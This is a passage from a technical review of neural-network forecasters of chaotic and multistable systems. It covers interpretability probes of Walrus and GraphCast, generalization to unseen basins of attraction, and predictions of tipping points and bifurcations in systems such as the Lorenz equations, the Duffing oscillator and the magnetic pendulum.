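The autoencoder gave the best result, but Hu and colleagues chose the settings for each representation on the same trajectory they used for the final scores. The remaining error was large, about 99% of the typical size of the target velocities. Multiplication did poorly, even though a factor of 1 would have left the forecast unchanged. The search for the best factor must therefore have failed, so the result is weak evidence against that kind of edit.

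The edits come after the network's mesh points have finished exchanging information, just before the activations become velocities. The experiment therefore shows how the final activations affect the output, but gives little evidence of how the network computed them. The method also depends on a steady rhythm, which chaotic motion lacks.

### The case for caution

In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) found the features of Walrus much harder to interpret than these results might suggest. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Walrus's twentieth block, which gave them 22,528 features. They chose which features to examine by comparing each one's total activity over time with the enstrophy of a shear flow (the squared rate of local rotation, added up over the whole flow).

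The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. But about 10% of all features (6% according to a figure caption in the paper) exceeded 0.30, the significance threshold obtained by randomly shuffling the enstrophy values. Even 6% is more than 1,000 features, so a significant correlation hardly narrows the search. On maps of the flow, some features marked the same structures in two simulations at an early time step, but not later. In a third simulation, even the top features showed no coherent pattern.

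The threshold is probably too low. Enstrophy changes gradually, and any two quantities that drift gradually over the same period are likely to be correlated. Shuffling removes the gradual change, so chance correlations look rarer than they are. The count of significant features is therefore less reliable, and there is more reason to distrust such correlations.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also compared Walrus's one-step predictions with the true simulation. The errors were invisible in plots, but the predictions' energy spectrum showed too little energy at intermediate scales and too much at small ones. Fear and colleagues judged their steered flows by eye, which this result suggests is unreliable.

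Rosenfeld and Sonnewald's results are compatible with Fear and colleagues' finding that a vortex direction can steer Walrus. Fear and colleagues studied a different block and started from a known contrast between two kinds of flow. An autoencoder may also split one such direction among many features. MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that this happened in their larger dictionaries, which detected cyclones less well. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald acknowledge that their methods, which covered one layer and included no interventions, may explain the lack of stable structure.

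The cyclone experiment is the best available answer to their objection. MacMillan and Ouellette showed more than a correlation, since changing the feature altered the storm in the expected direction and kept its forces nearly in balance. But the experiment covers only one of 4,096 features. The objection still applies to GraphCast's sea-ice features, which no one has tested by intervention.

### How much of this concerns chaotic forecasting

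Only two of these studies, Li and Ravela's and the one on GraphCast, examine networks that forecast clearly chaotic systems. Corbetta and de Jong's networks classify chaos but don't forecast it. Some flows Walrus simulates may be chaotic, but neither study of its internals reports Lyapunov exponents for them.

The GraphCast study also does not examine how small errors grow. Selz and Craig found that Pangu-Weather got this growth wrong for very small disturbances. Following such a disturbance through a network layer by layer could show where it dies out, and would tell researchers more about chaos than a search for familiar weather patterns would.

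None of these studies has reconstructed a forecaster's whole computation. Li and Ravela come closest, because their network has only 31 parameters and they list them all, but the operations they describe don't explain why those values produce the Lorenz attractor. Explaining even one of GraphCast's storm forecasts would require tracing which inputs activate the cyclone feature and how the later layers convert it into wind and pressure. It would also require accounting for the information that GraphCast stores on the connections between mesh points, which the autoencoder did not cover. MacMillan and Ouellette leave that work for the future.

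## Forecasts from unfamiliar initial conditions

Forecasting from a new starting state is an easy test if the system soon reaches familiar states, as it does when the training data cover its only attractor. The test is harder if the data lack part of the attractor, and harder still if the starting state leads to an unseen attractor or, in a system without friction, has an energy absent from the data. In these harder cases, the data don't determine what the network should predict, so the result depends on how the network generalizes beyond them.

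### Gaps in the record of one attractor

In *Generalization properties of feed-forward neural networks trained on Lorenz systems* (2019), Sebastian Scher and Gabriele Messori trained networks on data with part of the Lorenz attractor removed. The networks made poor short forecasts from states in the missing part, and their long rollouts did not cover it well unless it was small. Scher and Messori found that different parts of a network had specialized in different regions of the state space, so the network had learned separate local rules rather than one law. However, their networks did generalize to unseen regions of a larger system that Lorenz devised as a simplified atmosphere.

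Such failures aren't inevitable. Li and Ravela's five-unit network traced a quarter of the same attractor that was missing from its training data, although larger networks can fit the same data in many more ways.

The strongest storms are so rare that a few decades of weather records contain very few of them. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet, a network that forecasts global weather, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, and another had the data with all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed. The two were about equally accurate on global weather, so the usual scores did not reveal that the second could not forecast category 5 storms accurately. It had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

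Versions whose training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean kept some skill there, apparently because the data still included strong cyclones in other oceans. GraphCast forecast a 2024 storm in Dubai eight days ahead, although the storm brought twice the region's highest rainfall in the training data. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), Sun and colleagues similarly attribute this to training on comparable or stronger storms in other regions. They found no evidence that the network had extrapolated from weaker ones.

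### Two errors that count missed basins

If a system has several attractors, whole basins may be missing from the training data. Göring and colleagues argue that the mean squared error can't reliably reveal this, because it can be large even for a perfect model of a chaotic system, doesn't measure long-run properties, and may not show that an attractor is missing. They define two other errors, each combining results from starting states throughout a test region U.

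The statistical error compares where trajectories spend their time. From each start x, one runs the true system and the model for the same length of time and collects the states that each visits. These form two distributions, μ and μ̂. To measure the distance W between them, one projects both onto a line, matches states of equal rank and averages the gaps, then repeats this for many random directions and takes the mean. The error is

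E_stat = ∫_U W(μ(x), μ̂(x)) dx.

For example, suppose the true trajectory of a two-variable system and the model's trajectory come to rest 6.3 units apart. If we ignore the motion before that, W is 2/π times 6.3, or about 4.

The topological error counts the starts that lead to the wrong kind of long-run motion:

E_top = 1 − (1/vol U) ∫_U 1(x) dx.

Here vol U is the volume of the region, and 1(x) equals one if a start passes all of the following tests and zero otherwise:

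- The model's Lyapunov exponents have the same signs as the true ones.
- Its largest exponent is within a set tolerance of the true one (25% in the experiments).
- The set it settles on lies close to the true one, with no point of either set farther than a chosen distance from the other.

Suppose an unseen basin fills 30% of the test region and the model is wrong about every initial condition in it. The integral is then at most 70% of the volume, so the topological error is at least 0.3. If the model is also wrong about 10% of the initial conditions in the other basins, the error is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

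Göring and colleagues prove that a missed attractor adds to both errors in proportion to the volume of its basin. The example shows this for the topological error. For the statistical error, the volume is multiplied by a typical distance between the true and predicted distributions, so confusing two distant attractors adds more error than confusing two close ones. Computing either error requires true trajectories from the unseen basin, so researchers can use them to test a network on a known system, but not to detect a missed attractor when they only have recordings from one basin.

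### What the theorem on unseen basins proves

Göring and colleagues call a problem strictly learnable if every model that makes no error in the training basins also makes none in the unseen ones. They prove that this condition fails for general-purpose models, which can represent any smooth law of motion.

The proof constructs a counterexample. Let f be the true law. Choose a small patch inside the unseen basin, away from its attractor, and a smooth function Λ that equals one on the patch and zero outside a slightly larger area. Let s be a law that draws nearby states to rest at a point in the patch. Then

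g(x) = f(x) + Λ(x)[s(x) − f(x)]

is identical to the true law outside the larger area, so it is perfect in the training basin. Inside the patch, it has an attractor that the true system lacks. Moving the resting point gives infinitely many such laws, and no amount of data from the training basin can rule them out.

The theorem proves that some models with perfect training results are wrong elsewhere. Not all of them are, because f itself belongs to the same class and is also perfect in the training basin. The theorem also doesn't show which of these models a given training method will produce. The stronger claim that general-purpose networks will usually fail in unseen basins therefore rests on experiments as well as on the theorem.

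A companion theorem covers methods that build a law from a fixed list of terms, such as x, x² and xy. If the list contains the right terms, a single trajectory from one basin usually determines every coefficient, and therefore the law in every basin. But the method may fail if a necessary term is missing.

### Three networks trained on one basin

Göring and colleagues ran their main experiments on the Duffing system,

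x″ = −½x′ + x − x³/10,

a damped oscillator that comes to rest at x = 3.16 or x = −3.16. Its motion is not chaotic. They used four trajectories from one basin to train a recurrent network, a reservoir computer and a neural ODE, and trained each type 50 times.

All three types reproduced the training trajectories but failed to generalize to the other basin. A common failure was to send starting points in the unseen basin to the known attractor. Reversing the signs of position and velocity turns one basin into the other, so each basin fills half of any test region symmetric about the origin. A model that sends every starting point to the same attractor therefore has a topological error of at least 0.5 in such a region.

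The networks failed in the same way on a Lorenz-like system with two separate chaotic attractors. The neural ODE did worst, and its forecasts diverged for many starting states.

As a control, the researchers trained the same designs on data from both basins. All of them learned both attractors, with statistical errors below 0.003 on the Duffing system and between 0.06 and 0.14 on the chaotic system. So the networks could represent the whole system. More data from a single basin made no difference for the recurrent network.

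Another experiment tested whether networks would keep a correct solution during further training. Göring and colleagues took recurrent networks that already handled both Duffing basins and trained them further on data from only one. The networks' error hardly changed in that basin but grew about twentyfold in the other. The same happened with two systems with pairs of chaotic attractors.

Part of the reason is that data from one basin constrain the network's weights less. The training error was flat along about 311 of some 504 independent directions in which the weights could change, compared with about 182 when the data covered both basins. The weights can drift along these flat directions without increasing the training error, and the drift can destroy the second attractor.

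The starting weights matter too. Before training, recurrent networks with the small random weights that researchers usually choose had a single resting state. Networks with larger weights had more complex dynamics but were almost impossible to train.

### A reservoir computer that found the unseen basin

In *Learning Beyond Experience*, Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) found the opposite for the same Duffing system and parameters. They trained a reservoir computer with only 75 units on ten short trajectories, all from the left-hand basin, with random initial positions and velocities between −10 and 10. To start a forecast, they set the reservoir's internal state by feeding it the first ten observed points of a new trajectory, then let it run on its own output.

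In a sample of 36 initial conditions from both basins, the reservoir predicted the wrong attractor for only one. Its forecasts correctly located a resting point that none of its training trajectories reached. When Norton and colleagues gave it positions without velocities and tested it on a grid of 22,500 initial conditions, it was still accurate except near the boundary between the basins.

The result depended on the range of initial conditions used in training. When Norton and colleagues drew them from between −6 and 6, the reservoir still predicted the second attractor but made errors in the outer part of the test region. When they narrowed the range to between −4 and 4, the reservoir predicted a false resting point near x = 1.11 instead of the true one at 3.16. A reservoir trained on both basins still did well with data this narrow, provided the test initial conditions were also close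 to the center.

The shape of the basins suggests why. An oscillator moving left past the unseen resting point at x = 3.16 needs a speed of at least 3.3 to get over the hump at x = 0 and come to rest on the other side. With widely spread starts, many training trajectories pass that point quickly before they settle on the left, so the data include the force there, though not at low speed. With starts between −4 and 4, only about 1.5% of the left-hand basin's possible starts lie beyond x = 3.16, so ten trajectories will usually include none that pass it. In the successful experiments, the training trajectories therefore gave the network some information about the unseen basin by passing around it.

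Norton and colleagues' results are consistent with the theorem, which allows that a method may happen to find a model that generalizes. The researchers agree that data from one region never determine the law in another, so a method can succeed only if it has a suitable bias. They suggest that a reservoir computer may be biased towards simple laws, since its training fits only the output layer and penalizes large weights.

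The results count against the broader claim that reservoir computers trained on one basin generally fail. The two reservoirs differed in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Göring and colleagues' reservoir had 500 units and no penalty on large weights, and it started each forecast from one observed state instead of ten. The training trajectories also differed. Changing these factors one at a time would show which matter.

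### Three magnets

The magnetic pendulum is a harder test. An iron bob hangs above three magnets at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and friction eventually brings it to rest near one of them. Its horizontal position (x, y) obeys

x″ = −ω²x − ax′ + Σ (xᵢ − x)/Dᵢ³

and a matching equation for y. Here ω is the pendulum's natural frequency, a is the friction, xᵢ is the position of magnet i, and Dᵢ is the bob's distance from that magnet. The attractors are resting states, so the long-run motion is not chaotic. But the bob can wander erratically before it settles, and the three basins are so finely interleaved that a tiny error can send a forecast to the wrong magnet.

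Zhang and Cornelius (2022), in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, first tested whether a reservoir computer could reproduce the one trajectory it was trained on, which should have been easy. Before each forecast, they fed it a stretch of the true motion, called a warm-up. In their main example, the forecasts failed unless the warm-up lasted about six time units. Shortly after that, the pendulum's bob no longer had enough energy to leave the magnet it was near, so the outcome was already almost decided. Other initial conditions gave the same pattern, and doubling the reservoir's size didn't help.

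Norton and colleagues later got better results with a larger reservoir and more varied data. They trained a reservoir of 2,500 units on 100 trajectories that all ended at the same magnet and used warm-ups of two time units. It predicted the correct magnet for 67% of the initial conditions, compared with 47% for guessing the magnet nearest to the bob at the end of the warm-up. Shorter warm-ups reduced the reservoir's accuracy to 57% and 54%.

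The map of predicted basins resembled the true one, and only 9 of 90,000 forecasts ended at a place with no attractor. But the 67% accuracy includes starts in the training basin, about a third of the total. If the reservoir had been right about all of those, its accuracy in the two unseen basins would have been only about 50%. Near one unseen magnet, the predicted bob circled endlessly instead of coming to rest.

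Zhang and Cornelius also tested next-generation reservoir computing, a method that has no random network. It predicts the next state as

x(t + 1) = x(t) + W g(t),

where g(t) is a list of features that the researchers choose, calculated from the last few states, and W is a matrix of fitted weights. This method needs almost no warm-up, but its accuracy depended heavily on the features. With powers and products of the variables, most forecasts ran off to infinity or ended at the wrong magnet. With 1,000 bell-shaped functions of position, similar in form to the magnetic forces, it did better than chance. With the exact force terms from the equations, it was nearly perfect.

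The results in the table all use the same pendulum settings and region of starting points. Except for the model trained on a single trajectory, the next-generation models were trained on starting points from across the whole test region, so their rows don't test forecasts in unseen basins.

| Method | Basins in the training data | Starts assigned to the wrong magnet |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | none | 67% |
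| Magnet nearest to the bob after the warm-up | none | 53% |
| Reservoir computer with 2,500 units | one | 33% |
| Next-generation, 1,000 bell-shaped functions | all three | 46.6% |
| Next-generation, exact force terms | all three | 1.4% |
| Next-generation, exact force terms, one trajectory | one | 15% |
| Next-generation, force terms with magnets misplaced by up to 0.01 | all three | over 50% |

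With the exact terms, a single trajectory ending at one magnet was enough to recover all three basins with 85% accuracy, and finer time steps raised the accuracy to over 98%, as Göring and colleagues' theorem on fixed lists of terms would suggest. But when the assumed positions of the magnets were off by only 1% of the distance between them, the predictions were little better than guesses. Few people who need to learn a system from data know its forces that precisely, and those who do could write down the equations instead.

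On a system with such fine basins, a slightly wrong law gives many wrong outcomes, so the last row of the table doesn't mean that the model had learned a wildly wrong law. Zhang and Cornelius's models sometimes predicted the wrong magnet even from starting points in their training data, although they fitted every step of those trajectories closely. A high error rate on this pendulum is therefore not enough on its own to tell whether a model extrapolated badly or just made small errors everywhere.

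### When more data makes forecasts diverge

Training a network on trajectories from more starts can make its forecasts from new starts worse. *How more data can hurt* (Zhang, Roque dos Santos and Cornelius, 2024) tested the next-generation method, with 1,000 bell-shaped functions, on noise-free data from a pendulum that hung higher above the magnets, which makes the basins simpler. After training on 100 trajectories, the model assigned about 20% of starts to the wrong magnet. After training on 1,000, it predicted a single step more accurately, but every forecast ran off to infinity.

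The trouble came from giving the model both the current state and the previous one. Over a short time step, the two velocities are almost equal. If the right rule gives the current velocity a weight of 1, weights of 1,000 on the current velocity and −999 on the previous one can fit recorded data about as well. But in a rollout with those weights, an error of 0.001 in only one of the velocities changes the result by about 1. Zhang and colleagues found pairs of large weights with opposite signs in their trained models, and the weights grew as they added trajectories.

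A stronger penalty on large weights delayed the breakdown, so they recommend raising the penalty along with the amount of data, or adding a little noise during training. Liu and colleagues' planetary transformer also needed noise to keep its rollouts stable. The pendulum result means that a model can fail from an unfamiliar start even if it has learned the law in that region. Its one-step rule may be accurate there, but the forecast can still become unstable when the model runs on its own output. Testing the one-step error and the rollout separately would distinguish this instability from a failure to learn the law.

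### An energy test for the double pendulum

The energy of a frictionless double pendulum stays constant, which divides the state space much as basins of attraction would, although the pendulum has none. Whether an initial condition is unfamiliar therefore depends much more on its energy than on its angles.

A double pendulum with unit masses and lengths, released from rest with both rods at the same angle θ, has an energy of 3g(1 − cos θ) above the hanging position. If a network is trained on releases at every 10 degrees and tested on a release at 105 degrees, the release angle is new, but the test energy of 37.0 joules lies between those of the training releases at 100 degrees (34.5 joules) and 110 degrees (39.5 joules). Most motion at these energies is chaotic and covers much of the available state space, so it soon passes close to many training states. Success on this test therefore shows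 that the network can interpolate, but gives little evidence about whether it has learned the law at other energies.

A stricter test is to train a network on one band of energies and test it outside that band. The band needs some width because data from a single energy can fail to determine the law, even when its terms are known. If every training state has energy E₀, adding any multiple of E − E₀ to the law doesn't change how well it fits the data. Göring and colleagues give the harmonic oscillator as an example and note that many energy-conserving systems may have the same problem.

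With the masses, lengths and gravity fixed, the test could go as follows:

1. Train several networks on trajectories between 60 and 75 joules. Standing both rods upright takes 58.9 joules, so the pendulum can reach every combination of angles in this band. Supply each angle as a sine and a cosine, so that a full turn doesn't count as a new position.
2. Test on starts that the training left out, some inside the band, some at 85 to 95 joules and some at 30 to 45. Cabrera and colleagues found that almost every start at these energies leads to chaos, so a difference in the results can't come from a change to regular motion.
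3. Train the same networks on energies from 25 to 100 joules and test them on the same starts. If they also fail at 90 joules, the cause is the design or the amount of data, not the gap in the data.
4. Run context parroting on the training recordings as a nearest-neighbor baseline.

The training band includes every combination of angles, so the higher test energies involve new speeds but no new positions. This makes it easier to tell what a network failed to learn. A training band below 58.9 joules would leave out some positions near the top, so tests at higher energies would mix new positions with new speeds.

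The energy error is the simplest result to interpret. When a forecast starts at 90 joules, the baseline can only copy states with at most 75 joules, so its energy is wrong by at least 15 joules from the first step. If a network's forecast also drops quickly towards 75 joules, the network is reproducing motion like that in its training data. If its energy error is as small as for held-out starts inside the band, it has learned how the motion depends on speed well enough to extrapolate. The test must calculate energy with the system's true energy function, not the one that a network with built-in mechanics has learned.

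The largest Lyapunov exponent is a separate check because it varies with energy. It can be computed from the network's derivatives and compared with the true exponents at the test energy and inside the training band. A value close to the one inside the band would suggest that the network has carried its behavior there over to the new energy. The comparison is meaningful only while the forecast stays near its initial energy, so a network whose energy drifts quickly has already failed and can't be tested this way.

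A faster pendulum may be more chaotic, so even the exact equations could forecast it for fewer seconds. Forecast horizons at different energies therefore need to be compared in Lyapunov times, using the true exponent at each energy. If a network's forecast lasts six Lyapunov times inside the band and three outside it, at 90 joules, its errors at 90 joules are effectively e³, or about 20, times as large. The network might still beat the baseline easily, but it would not have learned the law equally well at both energies.

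## Forecasts under unfamiliar parameters

Unlike a new starting state, a new parameter value changes the law of motion. A network trained only at ρ = 28 could match the Lorenz equations perfectly at that value and still have no information about ρ = 20. When a parameter passes a critical value, the type of motion can also change, which mathematicians call a bifurcation. For example, a steady state can give way to chaos, or a chaotic attractor can disappear. Forecasting across a bifurcation is the kind of test Zhang and Gilpin asked for, one that a model can't pass by copying.

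### Why the Lorenz system settles at ρ = 20

For ρ above 1, the Lorenz system has two steady states with moving air, at x = y = ±√(β(ρ − 1)) and z = ρ − 1. The system can come to rest at one of them only if small displacements from it die away. Near either state, a displacement changes as e^(λt), where λ is one of the three solutions of

λ³ + (σ + β + 1)λ² + β(σ + ρ)λ + 2σβ(ρ − 1) = 0.

The steady states lose stability when two of the solutions become purely imaginary, λ = ±iω. Substituting this gives ω² = β(σ + ρ) from the imaginary part and (σ + β + 1)ω² = 2σβ(ρ − 1) from the real part. Eliminating ω leaves

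ρ = σ(σ + β + 3)/(σ − β − 1),

which is 24.74 for σ = 10 and β = 8/3.

A trajectory close to a steady state spirals around it. At ρ = 20, its distance from the steady state shrinks by about 11% per turn, while at ρ = 28 it grows by about 6%. A network trained on chaos near ρ = 28 must therefore predict that this slow growth becomes slow shrinkage at ρ = 20, and a modest error in its slopes would make the predicted trajectory spiral outward instead.

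The chaotic attractor persists below ρ = 24.74, down to about 24.06. Between these two values, whether the motion settles depends on the starting state. Even at ρ = 20, a trajectory may circle both wings for a while before it comes to rest, so a forecast there has to be long before anyone can judge it.

### Three ways to supply the parameter

A forecasting network can receive the parameter as an extra input. Researchers train it on recordings from several known parameter values and then give it a new value. Recordings from a single value are not enough, because they don't show how the system's behavior changes with the parameter.

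The parameter can also drift slowly during one long recording. The network then has to learn the trend and continue it, though its input may not identify which parameter is changing.

A hierarchical model infers a number for each recording, called a latent feature, that distinguishes the recorded system from the others. All the systems share the rest of the model. To forecast a system's behavior at an unseen parameter value, researchers have to work out the latent feature for that value.

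Zero-shot forecasting is easier for a pretrained network if its input includes a recording from the new parameter value. A recording at ρ = 20, for example, may already show the motion settling.

### Anticipating a collapse

Kong, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse*, added a parameter input to a reservoir computer:

r(t + Δt) = (1 − α)r(t) + α tanh[Ar(t) + W_in u(t) + kW_b(b + b₀)].

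Here r is the reservoir's internal state, u is the state of the system and b is the parameter. The matrices A, W_in and W_b are fixed, and α, k and b₀ are settings chosen in advance.

They studied a bifurcation called a crisis, in which a chaotic attractor grows until it touches the boundary of its own basin. Beyond that point, the motion still looks chaotic for a random length of time and then escapes. In their food chain model, escape means that the predator goes extinct. This happens when K, the environment's capacity to support the species at the bottom of the chain, exceeds 0.99976.

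The reservoirs were trained on chaotic recordings at K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The average critical value predicted by 500 of them was 0.9997, with a quoted uncertainty of 0.0004. For the Ikeda map, a model of light in an optical cavity, training at 0.91, 0.94 and 0.97 gave a prediction of 1.00 ± 0.01, compared with a true value of 1.0027. In both systems, the critical value was above the training range by about half the range's width.

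The reservoirs also predicted how long the chaos lasts before the collapse, which for the food chain was about 1,350 time units on average, compared with a true average of about 1,330. However, Kong and colleagues measured the true lifetimes at 0.0002 beyond the system's critical point and the predicted lifetimes at 0.0002 beyond each reservoir's own critical point, so the comparison leaves out errors in the critical point. If the quoted uncertainty of 0.0004 is the spread between reservoirs, many single reservoirs would have predicted no collapse at the true K. The researchers acknowledge that individual reservoirs make large errors and recommend averaging over many. Errors also grow as the training values get further from the transition.

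These forecasts do not show when a particular collapse will happen, because the timing depends on the details of a chaotic trajectory. They also do not reliably give the system's state after the collapse, because the training data contain no collapsed states. A reservoir's output can also diverge to infinity for purely numerical reasons, which a careless test might count as a predicted collapse. *RC Prediction* (2026), a software package for reservoirs with a parameter input, includes criteria for telling the two apart.

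*Dynamical analysis of a parameter-aware reservoir computer* (2024) uses dynamical systems theory to explain why such predictions work. They probably work partly because predicting a crisis requires only mild extrapolation. The law changes smoothly with the parameter, and the escape starts close to states that were already part of the attractor. A reservoir can therefore predict the crisis by continuing a gradual trend, without learning anything about distant parts of the state space.

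### Transformers on the same task

In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026) gave transformers the same task, also with three training values per system. They trained 50 networks of each type and made 20 forecasts with each, raising the parameter step by step until the forecast collapsed or the search range ended.

| System | True critical value | Reservoir: collapses predicted | Reservoir: critical value | Transformer: collapses predicted | Transformer: critical value |
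|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 0.99976 | 100% | 0.99986 | 38% | 1.14958 |
| Power grid | 2.98983 | 100% | 2.98983 | under 1% | 3.02578 |
| Ikeda map | 1.0027 | 100% | 1.0073 | 0% | none |

Past the critical value, the transformers usually kept predicting oscillations like those in training. Zhai and colleagues write that transformers never predicted a collapse, but in their own food chain results, transformers predicted one 38% of the time. Those collapses came far too late, with the predicted critical value off by more than seven times the width of the training range.

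They suggest that a reservoir succeeds because it is itself a dynamical system that changes smoothly with its parameter input, while a transformer learns rules for continuing recent patterns. They present this as a heuristic argument, and the experiment allows other explanations. The transformers were already worse forecasters at the training parameters, with errors 4 to 13 times those of the reservoirs. Training at only three parameter values also gives a model with about a million trainable weights very little information about how to respond to a fourth. Training on many more values would test whether the transformers failed because of their design or because of the limited data.

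### A parameter that drifts

Patel and Ott (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics*, considered a harder case, in which the forecaster doesn't know the parameter. Their reservoir computer received only the system's state and a signal that rose steadily with time, like a clock. In the Lorenz system, they let ρ drift as

ρ(t) = ρ₀ + ρ₁e^(t/100),

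trained on the motion before t = 0 and forecast what came after.

In one experiment, a network trained only on periodic motion predicted the change to chaos, but somewhat later than it occurred. During training, ρ rose from about 154 to 162, and the true system becomes chaotic near ρ = 166. At t = 60 the true trajectories were chaotic and the forecasts were still periodic, but by t = 80 both were chaotic and the distributions of their peaks agreed well.

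When the drift was much smaller (ρ₀ = 165.5, ρ₁ = 0.1), the forecasts stayed periodic after the true system had become chaotic. They predicted the change to chaos once random disturbances were added to the true system. Patel and Ott explain that noise knocks the trajectory off its cycle, so the recording shows how the system behaves near the cycle. A large drift has a similar effect because it moves the cycle.

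They also tested the transition from rest to chaos at ρ = 24.74. With noise in the system and ρ at 22.5 when the forecast began, the reservoir correctly predicted that the steady state would become unstable. But its forecast then left the range of the true attractor and diverged. The recording had covered only the region near the steady state, far from the chaotic attractor.

A hybrid of the reservoir and a deliberately wrong physical model did much better. The physical model used the Lorenz equations with σ = 20 and β = 16/3, twice the true values. By the formula above, its steady states stay stable up to ρ = 41.5, beyond the forecast window. The hybrid predicted both the transition and the chaos that followed, although often late, and fewer than 1% of its forecasts missed the transition. The physical model still included much correct information, such as the form of the equations and the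 exact course of ρ over time.

Patel and Ott suspect that recordings alone usually won't be enough to predict transitions like this one, in which the system jumps to a distant attractor that already existed. On the drift from 154 to 162, their reservoir missed the transition when they chose its settings only for accurate short forecasts, but predicted it when the settings also had to reproduce the long-run distribution of states.

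### What Trede and colleagues changed

Göring and colleagues' group has since studied why hierarchical models fail beyond their training parameters. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, consider models in which the weights for system j are

θⱼ = θ_c + lⱼθ_v.

All systems share θ_c and θ_v, and only the latent feature lⱼ differs. They identify three shortcomings.

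In the Lorenz system, ρ appears in only one of the nine entries of the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes. An ordinary hierarchical model can give l too many effects, because a change in l can alter every entry. Training doesn't remove unwanted effects that do little harm in the training range, but they grow in proportion to the distance beyond it. Trede and colleagues prove that the resulting errors in the growth rates can also increase in proportion to that distance. The proof gives an upper limit, so it shows that false bifurcations are possible but not that they must occur. To reduce the unwanted effects, the researchers penalize the sizes of the entries of θ_v and restrict it to a low rank, which limits the number of independent ways l can change the weights.

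**Position tied to speed.** In real systems, a parameter may move a steady state in one way and change the rate of return to it in another. In the Lorenz system, ρ enters the Jacobian linearly, while x and y at the steady states grow as √(ρ − 1). A single feature ties the two effects together. Take the one-variable model

z′ = −(1 + l)z + (1 + 3l).

The model rests at z = (1 + 3l)/(1 + l), which is 1 when l is 0, 2 when l is 1, and stays below 3 for all positive l. The rate of return, 1 + l, grows without limit as l increases. If the true steady state keeps moving as the rate of return rises, the model can't follow it. Trede and colleagues therefore use a method they call feature splitting, in which one feature controls the weights that affect the Jacobian and another controls those that only shift the motion. In the example, replacing 3l with 3m, where m is a separate feature, lets the model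 rest anywhere.

**Time steps.** Even if the law of motion depends linearly on a parameter, its effect over a finite step does not. If x′ = px, for example, a step of length Δt multiplies x by

e^(pΔt) = 1 + pΔt + ½p²Δt² + …

A recurrent network whose weights are linear in l can't reproduce the squared term. Trede and colleagues have no remedy, but they derive a formula for how far such a network can extrapolate before the missing term exceeds a chosen tolerance. Neural ODEs avoid the problem because they learn the rate of change itself.

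### Predictions across the transitions

Trede and colleagues trained networks on the Lorenz system at 16 values of ρ between 5 and 22.5, where every trajectory eventually comes to rest, and tested them at 30 values from 22.5 to 35. In the training range, neural ODEs did about equally well with or without the penalty and the rank limit. Those without them failed at the transition to chaos, while those with them reproduced the chaotic motion well beyond it. The recurrent networks showed the same difference. At ρ = 29, the forecast from the network with the penalty traced the chaotic attractor, while the forecast from the one without it came to rest.

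The other test system was the Selkov system, whose motion is not chaotic:

x′ = −x + ay + x²y

y′ = b − ay − x²y.

With a = 0.1, this system comes to rest when b is above 0.79, cycles when b is between 0.42 and 0.79, and comes to rest again when b is below 0.42, according to a stability calculation like the one for the Lorenz system. The models were trained on 15 values of b between 0.8 and 1.1, all in the upper resting range. As b decreased, models with feature splitting predicted both where cycling starts and where it stops, though the stopping point is further from the training range than that range is wide. Models with a single feature did much worse, and giving them two features without splitting didn't produce the same improvement.

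The benefit of each remedy depended on the system. On the Selkov system, feature splitting accounted for most of the improvement, and the penalty added no consistent gain. On the Lorenz system, splitting alone did not prevent failure, and combining it with the penalty gave the lowest errors. Someone working with an unknown system would not know in advance which remedy to use.

The experiments hardly test the third shortcoming, because the squared term depends on the square of the matrix that multiplies the parameter in the Jacobian, and this square is zero for both ρ and b. The matrix for ρ has only one nonzero entry, which is off the diagonal, and b does not appear in the Selkov system's Jacobian.

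The error measure is also limited because it compares only the highs and lows of one variable in the true and predicted motion. A model could therefore have a low error with the wrong timing or the wrong Lyapunov exponents. The errors are medians of ten training runs, but Trede and colleagues' Selkov bifurcation diagrams come from the best run of each type.

The Lorenz result is nevertheless surprising, because Patel and Ott's reservoir had diverged after the same transition. The training data may explain much of the difference. Patel and Ott used one trajectory near a steady state, whereas Trede and colleagues used 160 trajectories from widely spread starting points. At the higher training values, many of these would have circled both wings before settling, so the training data probably covered much of the region that the chaotic attractor later occupies. Norton and colleagues' successful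 training data similarly passed around the unseen basin. Training on trajectories that start close to the steady states would show how much the remedies achieve without such broad coverage.

### What the forecasts assume

Trede and colleagues call their predictions zero-shot because the model needs no retraining and no data from the new regime. However, forecasting a new regime still requires its parameter value. After training, they plot the learned features against the known values of ρ or b, fit a power law or a parabola, and read off the feature for the new value. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the method works without explicit knowledge of the true control parameters, since only the training works without them.

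The remedies also add assumptions about physics. The parameter must enter the equations linearly, or through a single function such as its square, and must affect only a few parts of the law. The relation between feature and parameter must also follow a simple curve that continues beyond the data. Trede and colleagues list many textbook systems with linear dependence, including models of epidemics and nerve cells, but acknowledge that other systems may not meet the assumptions. These assumptions are weaker than assuming a full list of terms, but without some such assumption the training data would not determine the forecast.

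### Whether a feature that follows ρ has captured it

Several research groups have found that the networks' latent features closely track the true control parameters, often linearly, even though the networks were never given the parameter values. This does not necessarily mean that the networks discovered the parameters.

Close tracking of ρ is weaker evidence than it looks. If the recordings differ only in ρ, a model that uses a single feature to fit them all must give that feature a different value for each ρ. If the value also varies smoothly with ρ, it must either keep rising or keep falling as ρ increases. Any successful model would therefore show this pattern, whatever it had learned about the effect of ρ.

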